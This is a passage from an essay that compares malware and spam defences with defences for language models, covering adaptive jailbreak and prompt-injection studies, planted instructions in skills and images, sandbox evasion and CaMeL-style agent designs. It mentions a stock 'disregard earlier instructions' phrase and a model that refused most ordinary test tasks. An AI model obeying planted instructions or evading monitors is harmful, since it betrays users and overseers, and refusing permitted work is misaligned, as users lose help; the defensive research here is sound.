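This leaves open a more modest hope. Cohen's troublesome program is different for each detector, so perhaps analysts who had captured one particular virus and studied it completely could always write a perfect detector for that one. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that for some viruses they can't. In symbols, with A standing for a detector and V for a virus:

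$$\text{Cohen: } \forall A\ \exists V \text{ such that } A \text{ fails on } V \qquad \text{Chess and White: } \exists V\ \forall A,\ A \text{ fails on } V$$

Their virus contains a slot that holds a small program. Each copy runs that program on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". When it spreads, it fills the new copy's slot with random code. Random code could be any program, so for any detector the analysts choose, one possible version of the virus has that detector in its slot and does the opposite of what the detector reports. Chess and White also showed that allowing a detector to confuse this virus with other viruses doesn't solve the problem.

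Neither proof rules out a very good detector. Cohen's proof rules out only a scanner that gets every case right, as Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A scanner can
 eliminate either missed viruses or false positives alone, by flagging every program or none. Cohen himself suggested accepting some errors of both kinds to catch a large number of viruses. Chess and White conceded that their virus was "not a remarkably viable" one and that no customer would mind if a scanner flagged its harmless relatives. They wrote that customers want a scanner that detects every working copy of a virus and hardly ever wrongly flags a program that is actually on somebody's computer. They knew of no theory for determining whether this was possible.

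Cohen thought that judging a program by its behaviour had the same limit. But Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that watches a program as it runs and can interrupt it couldn't be perfect, although someone would first have to define malicious behaviour without forbidding anything useful.

### Two tests of imperfect detectors

The proofs left the practical matter of how much the variants of real malware have in common. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007), in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, measured this for shellcode, the short code that an attacker injects into a running program through a bug. They put one piece of shellcode through six polymorphic engines, 10,000 times each, and compared the decoders, which are the part that has to stay unencrypted. A decoder is usually only 30 to 50 bytes long. They gave each engine a score for variety:

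$$\Pi = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{\eta}{n}\right)\bar{\delta}$$

The first bracket measures how widely the decoders spread through the space of all possible strings of $n$ bytes. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the decoders' covariance matrix. In the rest of the formula, $\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between two decoders and $\eta$ is the number of bytes that never change, so an engine scores lower if it leaves a fixed fragment in every decoder. Song and colleagues then scaled the scores so that completely random bytes got 1.00.

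The engines' variety scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91. The two weakest left large fixed pieces in every decoder, which a signature could easily match. An engine called CLET scored 0.63 and always left the same nine-byte string. The strongest, ADMmutate, left only four fixed bytes, too few for a usable signature. Song and colleagues then combined CLET and ADMmutate so that ADMmutate hid CLET's string. They concluded that defenders would do better to model normal traffic than to model attacks, though they did not call for dropping signatures at once. Their score measures variety, not how many attacks a real scanner would miss, so it shows that fixed fragments were running out but not how soon that would cause harm.

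Other researchers had already stopped matching bytes and were trying to match programs by what they did. Their detectors used static analysis, which reads a program's code without running it. One detector looked for any program that found its own file's name and then copied that file elsewhere, whatever instructions it used, so renaming or reordering the instructions made no difference.

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) built a tool to defeat such detectors. It rewrote compiled programs so that important values, such as where the program would jump next, came from calculations that were easy to run but hard to work out by reading the code. They tested it on three versions of real email worms. Four commercial scanners recognised all three before the rewriting. Afterwards, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three, while McAfee and AntiVir each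 caught two, but only because they matched bytes in the worms' stored data, which the tool had not changed. When the team overwrote the bytes McAfee matched, McAfee no longer detected those two worms, whether or not the tool had rewritten them. The detector that looked for self-copying missed all three rewritten worms.

The hardest version of the disguise ties each value to a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a formula such as

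$$(a \lor \lnot b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor d) \land \dots$$

and the task is to find true-or-false values that make every bracket true. The tool picks formulas for which no such values exist. When the program runs, it tries some random values, the formula fails, as it always must, and the program carries on with the number it needed. The running program had to check fewer than seven brackets on average. A static analyser has to establish that every combination of values fails, and with 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly, although good software solves many of them.

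The simpler disguise increased the code's size by 237% on average. Demanding programs took about 50% longer to run, but Moser and colleagues remark that this matters little to attackers, whose malware runs on other people's computers. The test covered only three worms, and nobody had yet found malware using these methods. The researchers considered flagging any program that appeared disguised, as Graham-Cumming suggested for image spam, but companies also disguise code to protect their intellectual property. They recommended running suspicious programs and observing their behavior.

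### What signatures still do well

Signatures remained useful because most attackers are lazy. In 1998, years after mutation engines had appeared, White's *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research* called the technology for known viruses "very successful". Song and colleagues noticed that many polymorphic engines in circulation still carried a copy of the shellcode from the article that had first popularised the method. Attackers had changed only the code around it.

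Matching a signature is also fast and rarely flags a harmless file, and the alert identifies the malware, so a technician knows what to remove. Slower methods don't have to examine the known threats that the scanner stops. A filter that stores known jailbreaks has the same advantages. It will stop people who copy a prompt from a forum, and they far outnumber the people who can write a new one.

### Attacks made to fit the defence

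Someone who writes a new jailbreak has an advantage over virus writers. An encrypted virus has to include its own decryptor, which scanners can look for. A multimodal model can already read many languages, common codes and handwriting, so a jailbreak written in one of these doesn't need to include a decoder.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack to suit the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Three defences added wording to the prompt, three trained the model on example attacks and four were separate filters. The other two relied on a secret, such as a hidden password that the model would fail to repeat if planted instructions had distracted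 it.

The team used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help. The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model trained on its own successes and failures. The search attacker kept a pool of attempts and had a language model rewrite the promising ones. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. All four proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and tried again. For each defence, the team chose the attackers that seemed most likely to succeed, and eight of the 12 defences faced both the search attacker and the human attackers.

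Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every test request. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, had been 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training helped those classifiers when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

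Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent reads messages and files that may contain planted instructions. These are the results for two models, with and without some of the defences:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini) | Median tries to first success (Gemini) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
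|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
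| MELON (reruns the task without the user's request) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed attack, a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, poorly predicted how well the search would do. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. PIGuard held up best of the filters, but Gemini completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, such as a note about company policy on calendar changes, so catching them would mean more false positives.

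The results also bear on the old argument for combining signals, because the team reports that its attacks got through even when several safeguards worked together. On an ordinary Llama model with PIGuard, the search succeeded 61% of the time. When the model also had MetaSecAlign's training, the median number of tries rose from 45 to 93, but the search still succeeded 64% of the time.

People did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The best single contestant succeeded in 75%. Comparing the search with the whole group favours the contestants, because hundreds of people each made their own attempts while the search ran once.

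Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computing power because, they say, they wanted to know whether the defences worked, not how much computing it would take to break them. An obvious objection is that almost any defence fails against unlimited effort. But security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Some defences, such as encryption, do rely only on the amount of computing needed to break them, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. The team would not call a defence secure if a rented cluster of processors could beat it in a day.

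This is a reply to developers who say that a defence is robust, but not to those who say only that it makes attacks take a lot of effort, which was often all that spam filters achieved. The table suggests that most of these defences didn't do that either. The median successful search against Gemini took 13 tries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting. Against GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search stopped after 800 tries without success, so they somewhat understate the effort that the attack took.

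The feedback the attackers got is a better reason for doubt. The search attacker saw each filter's confidence score, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Someone who plants instructions on a web page normally sees none of this. But they could practise on their own computer, since most of the filters in the study can be downloaded. Another reason for doubt is that the study did not include Anthropic's classifiers, which did much better in the bounty programmes.

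Every attack in the study was text, but images may suit automated attackers better. The team found gradient methods unreliable on text, because words are separate units and a small change of wording can shift the answer unpredictably. A pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts, and similar methods work quickly and reliably against image classifiers. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* reports that some 9,000 papers on such attacks had not produced a satisfactory long-term defence.

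### Instructions and data in the same memory

Williams-King, Oberman, Le and Bengio argue in that paper that language models have the same flaw as programs written in C and C++. Suppose a C program sets aside room for a ten-letter name and doesn't check the length. If someone enters a longer name, the extra letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that is the address of the next instruction to run, a carefully chosen name can give the attacker control of the program. The name was supposed to be data, but it can change which instructions run because the computer keeps both in the same memory.

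The paper attributes about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities to memory errors like this one. Decades of patches and detectors have not ended them, and researchers call the contest the "eternal war in memory". Programmers can avoid these errors by using a language such as Rust, Go or Python, which doesn't allow them, or by proving mathematically that a program has none. High assurance is expensive. In the paper's example, NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines to get it down to about four bugs, or 0.01 per 1,000 lines. Ordinary professional code of that length would have between 6,000 and 20,000 bugs.

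Language models don't separate instructions from data either, as David C's contrast with SQL injection showed. The paper's most striking example is a short sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. For 22 months, until July 2024, that sentence could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models. Images and audio add to the problem because their vectors join the same sequence as the words.

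The comparison fits prompt injection better than it fits jailbreaks. A firm boundary between instructions and data would stop a hidden line in a CV from acting as a command. It would do much less to stop the pupil who wants the maths tutor's worked answers, because a user's request arrives where instructions belong. The developer would still have to judge the content of the request. A boundary is also harder to draw in a model than in a program, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads, such as the steps in a manual.

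*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* predicts that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences, meaning ones that come with some guarantee. The results of Nasr and colleagues fit this prediction well. The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that work on defences lags "far behind" work on attacks, which also seems to fit. But that finding is based on the number and variety of published methods, and an attack is easier to publish because it only has to work once.

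Anthropic's filters are the main evidence against the prediction. They come with no guarantee, and Anthropic added them to existing models, so they are the kind of repair that should fail according to the paper. Yet attackers found universal jailbreaks only for the earlier versions. So far the prediction has held for prompt injection and most published defences, but it looks too broad for a well-funded filter that covers only a few subjects.

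The other half of the claim, that principled designs would do better, has some support. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, the planted instructions would have arrived too late to change the plan, so the attack would have failed. They add that these systems suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful, because it can't change its plan in response to what it reads.

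## The case for judging what a program or model does

An attacker can write a password-stealing program in countless ways, but every version has to read the passwords and send them somewhere. Some defenders therefore watch for the theft itself, or set up the computer so that programs from unknown sources can't reach the passwords.

The argument is especially attractive for cross-modal attacks. A prompt injection can arrive as text, a picture or a sound, but an attacker who wants a user's emails still needs the agent to send them. A defender who controls what the agent sends may therefore not need to interpret the input that carried the injection.

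### Learning what a program normally does

To open a file or use the network, a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used these calls to build a detector that needed no examples of attacks. It recorded the sequences of calls a program normally makes, then looked for unfamiliar ones.

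In their worked example, a program normally makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the detector notes which calls come one, two and three places later. Suppose the program runs again and makes an "open" call where the second "mmap" should be. The detector now finds four pairs it has never seen, such as one "open" directly after another in the fourth and fifth places. If it looks $k$ places ahead in a run of $L$ calls, the number of pairs to check is

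$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

With $k = 3$ and $L = 8$ that is 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The team profiled sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix computers, by sending it 112 varied test messages. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million calls, but the profile needed only about 1,500 entries, because new patterns almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. Mismatch rates against this profile were roughly 5–32% for other ordinary programs and 0.3–4.2% for successful attacks on sendmail.

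Those rates are low, and some are below the 1.8% produced by a simple mistake, in which two accounts forwarded their mail to each other in an endless loop. A threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold, so their study has no false positive rate. They expected to miss intruders who logged in with someone else's password and attacks in which the program made only its usual calls. Attackers have since widely exploited the second gap by using administration tools already installed on a computer, which technicians use every day for legitimate work.

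### Sandboxes and malware that recognises them

A sandbox is an isolated test machine where defenders run a suspicious file and record what it does, so packing and encryption do little to help malware evade it. Analysts first used sandboxes by hand but, according to the survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018), had to automate the work because of the number of files, which had reached more than 600,000 new samples a day at the security company McAfee.

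Malware authors responded by making their programs behave well during the test. A sandbox can spend only a few minutes on each file, so the malware can wait until the test ends. It can also look for signs of a test machine, such as very little memory, a single processor or traces of virtual machine software. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, built a tool that recognised and countered 53 of these tricks, so that the malware would keep running and reveal any others. They ran it on more than 180,000 Windows samples and found that the share using at least one trick rose from about 30% in 2016 to more than 40% in 2020.

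Defenders can respond by running files on physical computers, which is slower and more expensive, or by giving the malware false information about the machine. They can also run a file in two different environments and compare what it does. But using one of the tricks isn't reliable evidence of malice. Maffia and colleagues found four that were also common in legitimate software, and a harmless program may count processors just to decide how much work to do at once.

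Checks for virtual machines became less common in malware over the period. Maffia and colleagues think this is because companies now run so many servers on virtual machines that malware avoiding them would miss real victims. If they are right, a sandbox is hardest to evade when it closely resembles the computers that attackers want to infect.

### Detection on real computers

Malware has to act eventually on a victim's computer to be of any use, so many antivirus products monitor programs continuously after they start. The disadvantage is that the malware is then already running alongside the owner's real files.

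*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well machine-learning detectors identify malware from its behavior. The study used about a million recordings of programs running on customers' computers and set each detector to produce 1% false positives.

| Recordings used for training | Recordings used for testing | Malware caught |
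|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | about 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | about 49% |

Better training methods raised the last two figures only to 22% and 52%.

Part of the drop came from the choice of files. Antivirus products run signatures and other quick checks first, so the behaviour monitor sees only programs those checks couldn't classify. Accounting for this reduced detection from 95% to about 60%, even in the sandbox. The same program also behaves differently from one real computer to another, while related malware in a sandbox produces nearly identical recordings. The detectors had also learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware, because evasive malware often stops early when it recognises a sandbox. That sign doesn't work on a customer's computer.

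The results weaken the argument that attackers can't disguise behaviour. A detector has to learn what malicious behaviour looks like from examples, just as a spam filter learns which words suggest spam, and the examples can mislead it. The results don't mean that antivirus software misses half of all malware, because all the malware in the customers' recordings had already got past a commercial product.

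### Blocking macros

Defenders can avoid classifying a program's behaviour if they remove its ability to do harm. Microsoft did this with macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade the recipient to switch them on. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet because they were a common way to deliver malware, according to its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. The block applies regardless of what a macro does, so it also stops legitimate macros.

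*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, measured how attackers reacted. The use of macro attachments in attack campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using VBA macros, the kind used across Office, fell from just under 70 to about 21, according to Proofpoint counts reported by Computer Weekly. Meanwhile, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, such as archives and disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Containers were useful partly because Office identified files from the internet by a mark that Windows attached to them, and documents inside a container could lack that mark. Cisco Talos' *Following the LNK metadata trail* reports the same move from macros to shortcuts.

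Most of this happened before the block was fully in force. Microsoft announced the change for an older type of Excel macro in October 2021 and for VBA in February 2022. It introduced the VBA block around June, withdrew it and, according to Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes*, began rolling it out again on 27 July. The figures therefore largely reflect attackers preparing for the block. They also count campaigns, not infected computers, so they don't measure how much harm the block prevented.

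Attackers had trouble replacing macros. About a year later, Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* described criminals trying one method after another, with no reliable technique common to all of them. Even the gang behind Emotet, which sent more than 25 million messages in 2022, was slow to adapt, according to Proofpoint (2023). Losing macros made criminals redesign how they got into computers, which took far more work than repacking a virus with a packer they already had.

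The block also inconvenienced honest users. Microsoft suspended it after complaints, and Office Watch noticed that the company then added about a thousand words to its instructions for administrators, mostly about how to open files that the block had stopped.

### Answers and tool calls

A chatbot that can only talk does harm through its answers. A developer can check those answers regardless of the form the question took, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. An agent can also do harm through tool calls, which are requests for software to send an email, run a command or open a web page, for example. The developer can check each call or block certain calls entirely.

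The simplest check is to ask the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to request permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users grew tired of the requests and stopped paying attention to what they were approving. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, they were approving 97% of them. Users could run the agent in a sandbox instead, but then somebody had to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

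Most of those requests were probably safe, but Anthropic also tested people on dangerous ones. According to the website Hyrax, which cites the company's August announcement, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 requests. The button that switched on macros had the same weakness because it relied on a busy person to make the right decision each time.

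Anthropic has now made the classifier the default for most subscribers. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarises the company's earlier tests, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second rate is imprecise because the sample was so small.

### Malware in add-on skills

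A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load to learn a new task. A skill runs with the agent's access to the user's files and passwords. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format's release, and that one criminal campaign planted over 300 malicious skills on a marketplace.

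Users can scan a skill before they install it. Most scanners look for suspicious patterns, and some use a language model to judge the files. Ji and colleagues disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what the skills did. When the team packed the skills, much as malware authors pack programs, more than 90% got past each of the eight scanners tested. Just rewriting the suspicious parts got more than 80% past most of the scanners that relied on fixed rules.

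The team then built SkillDetonate, which has an agent use the skill in a sandbox and records the files it opens and the data it sends. If the skill unpacks new instructions while it runs, the agent carries those out too. If the skill tries to read a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a numbered marker in place of the real secret. SkillDetonate follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own text. It raises an alarm if the marker is about to reach an unapproved server or if the skill writes somewhere it shouldn't.

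| | Scanner from Cisco | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|
| Real malicious skills caught, as found | 98.6% | 87.6% |
| Caught after rewriting | 10.1% | 83.8% |
| Caught after packing | 9.6% | 90.5% |
| Harmless skills flagged, average | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Time per skill | 21 seconds | 153 seconds |

The harmless skills came from a separate benchmark, on which SkillDetonate caught 97% of the malicious skills. The scanner did better than SkillDetonate on undisguised malware and took a seventh of the time, so Ji and colleagues would keep scanners as a quick first check. Antivirus products use signatures in roughly the same way.

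Following the marker mainly reduced false positives. Without it, SkillDetonate caught about as many malicious skills but flagged 16% of the harmless ones, because harmless skills also open private files and use the network. The share of packed skills it caught on the benchmark fell from 95% to 30% when it no longer carried out unpacked instructions.

Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a malicious instruction that the agent read but did not follow, so there was no harmful behavior to observe. Others needed a server or an account that the sandbox didn't have. Real-world detection may be lower than 87%, because the team tested only the 622 of 703 skills whose harm it could reproduce in its sandbox. If the tool had missed the other 81, the rate would have been about 77%. Ji and colleagues warn that a skill could behave well in a sandbox, as malware does, and that they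 can reduce this problem but not solve it.

### How CaMeL limits an agent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does for agents roughly what Microsoft did for Office documents. It doesn't look for attacks at all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) classes it as a change in how an agent is built, as opposed to how somebody watches it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design and use the example of a user who asks for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. With a single agent, it would work like this:

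1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It never sees the applicants' records.
2. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the records to a separate, quarantined model, which writes the summary and has no tools of its own.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its origin. Before each tool call it checks the labels against the developer's rules, which might forbid sending private records outside the company.
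5. If the rules allow it, the interpreter sends the summary to Julie.

Suppose one applicant's record contains an instruction to email all the records to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may write something odd in the summary as a result. But the program has no step that sends an email, and nothing in the records can add one. The labels guard against subtler attacks, in which planted text changes a detail such as the address an email goes to.

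*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced performance on ordinary tasks much more when they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, without any of the optional rules in step 4. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it.

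The few successful attacks exploited how agents pass information to each other. The coordinator's program put the summary, which contained the planted text, inside its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model read the planted text as part of the instruction. The researchers fixed this with an extension called multi-CaMeL, which passes outside data between agents separately from the instructions. No attack succeeded against it.

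| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused to do 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because they looked like a security test, so its task figures leave them out.

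Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent couldn't change its plan, for example to fetch a second file mentioned in the first. The two strongest models lost the least on the tasks they attempted, presumably because they are better at predicting what they will need.

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's usefulness by 13 percentage points, or 21 with the extension, to prevent attacks that never worked on the model even without it. CaMeL therefore seems not worth using with the newest models, at least against attacks fixed in advance, which were the only kind tested. But GPT-5 Mini also looked safe against such attacks until Nasr and colleagues tried an adaptive search. CaMeL should hold up better against an adaptive attacker because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, although Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that the interpreter can lose track of where some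 data came from.

### An agent that reads a planted instruction in an image

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Each click depends on what is on the screen, which makes it difficult to plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepares for many things that might appear. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls for AgentDojo tasks. About half the plan goes unused in any one run.

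Suppose a user asks such an agent to look up a train time. An advert on the railway's website includes an image with written instructions for AI agents to email the user's saved passwords to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that sees the screenshot also chooses the next action, so it may follow those instructions.

In the CaMeL version, the planning model has already written the plan, which is to open the website, close any cookie notice, find the timetable, read the time and report it. A separate vision model looks at the screenshot and may well read the instruction in the advert, but it can only answer the plan's questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where its button is. The plan has no step for sending an email, so the agent does not send the passwords, even though no part of the system recognised the attack.

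An attacker could still make the advert look like a cookie notice. The vision model may then report its position, and the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions that the plan already contains. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the vision model had found, but attacks got past both checks. An optimised image succeeded even against a strict setting that produced many false positives. With these checks, the defender is again judging the content of pictures, although the attacker has much less to gain than before.

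Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counts as done if any of five attempts works. With a single attempt, the agent completed 28% of the tasks that Claude could do without the defence. An agent that fails at most of what it used to do is hard to sell, even if it is safe, but the researchers expect the gap to narrow as planning models improve.

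### When the user wants the harm

CaMeL protects users from other people. It treats the user's own request as fully trusted, so a user who asks for something harmful gets a plan for doing it. Permissions can still limit what a hostile user does through an agent, since an agent without an email tool can't send spam. But they do little against a jailbreaker who only wants information.

The company with the maths tutor, for example, could remove the model's access to the answer key. The pupil could then no longer get the key itself, but the model could still solve the problems, which it needs to be able to do to tutor well. Dangerous requests raise the same difficulty when the model can answer them without a tool. The developer can't see what the user does with the answer, so it has to judge the answer by its content or find out more about the person asking.

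## The case for judging who is asking

People who favour judging the source want defenders to keep a reputation for each sender, file or account, meaning a judgement based on its identity and past conduct. Attackers can change what they send as often as they like, but a trusted identity takes time or money to acquire, and its owner can lose it by abusing it. For example, a pupil can reword a request to the maths tutor in a few seconds, but getting a second school account is harder because the school gives each pupil only one.

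Sometimes the content of a request doesn't show whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. A programmer would ask this to fix the code, but a thief who had copied it could use the same words. Even a filter that understood text, images and sound perfectly couldn't tell the two apart.

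### Blocklists of sending addresses

Every computer that delivers mail over the internet has a numerical address, and the receiving server sees that address as soon as the connection opens. Most blocklists of known spammers' addresses use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory. To check the address 192.0.2.25, a mail server reverses the order of its four numbers and looks up a name such as 25.2.0.192.blocklist.example. If the name has an entry, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message before receiving any of it.

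Josephsen's *Homeless Vikings* (2006) traces the idea to 1994, when users of Usenet, a network of discussion groups, began sharing lists of abusive senders. In 1995 they started blocking every post from certain sites, mostly to pressure the sites' administrators to deal with their spammers. By 1996 spammers were sending through other people's mail servers, and the first real-time blocklists appeared in 1997.

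A blocklist checks only which computer delivers a message. The sender can write anything in the From line, so a criminal using an unlisted computer could still pose as the recipient's bank.

### A forged message and three checks

An email has two sender addresses. The reader sees the one in the From line, while mail servers use a separate envelope address to return mail they can't deliver. The original mail protocol checks neither.

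Suppose a criminal rents a server and registers the domain cheapmail.example. He sends a message with accounts@bank.example in the From line and his own domain in the envelope. The receiving server can run three checks:

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) compares the sending server's numerical address with a list that the owner of the envelope domain publishes in DNS. The envelope domain is cheapmail.example, and the criminal has put his own server on its list, so the message passes.
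2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature with a public key from DNS. The criminal doesn't have the bank's private key, but he can sign for cheapmail.example with his own. The message passes again.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) compares these results with the From line. Both passes belong to cheapmail.example, but the reader would see bank.example, so the message fails.

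In symbols, with $d$ for the domain that each check used and $\sim$ for a match between two domains:

$$\text{DMARC} = (\text{SPF} \land d_{\text{SPF}} \sim d_{\text{From}}) \lor (\text{DKIM} \land d_{\text{DKIM}} \sim d_{\text{From}})$$

What happens next is partly up to the bank, which publishes a policy on whether receivers should deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

The criminal could instead register a lookalike such as bank-help.example, publish correct records for it and pass all three checks, because they establish only where a message came from. The checks are still useful, since a domain's past conduct means little if anyone can forge its name. The lookalike has no history, so a mail provider can treat its first few thousand messages warily.

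### Josephsen's forecast

Spammers responded to address-based defences by borrowing identities with a good record, or at least no bad one. Many hijacked home computers, and Josephsen cites an IronPort study that found 80% of spam came from such machines. A spammer with the password to a real mailbox can also send through the provider's servers, and the message will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

Some spammers borrowed whole blocks of addresses. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and many accept these announcements unchecked. In Josephsen's example, a spammer announces a block of 16.8 million addresses, many of them unused. Companies that use parts of the block have announced those parts separately, and routers follow the more specific announcement, so the companies' traffic is unaffected and they have little reason to notice. The spammer sends mail from the unused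 addresses, which have never been on a blocklist, and withdraws the announcement within 15 minutes.

Josephsen thought this trick might make blocklists useless. He suspected that judging mail by how it arrived was a "dead end", and wrote that "if your anti-spam solution depends on IP addresses, you lose". He thought Bayesian filters, which judge mail by its content, had gone "unanswered" for four years, and he found it curious that anyone was still using both methods.

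He published this in December 2006, when spammers were responding to Bayesian filters by sending pictures that the filters couldn't read. Blocklists were still useful. In SpamAssassin tests by Biggio and colleagues on spam from the same months, blocklists and other network lookups caught messages that the Bayesian module missed.

Josephsen was right that a numerical address is easy to borrow, but mail providers have made borrowed addresses less useful. Outlook.com may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, according to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. Internet providers typically assign these addresses to homes, so mail sent directly from a hijacked home computer may be refused. Gmail slows down mail from an address without a matching reverse DNS entry, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. A spammer who borrows an unused block of addresses for 15 minutes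 probably won't have one.

### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft set rules for senders

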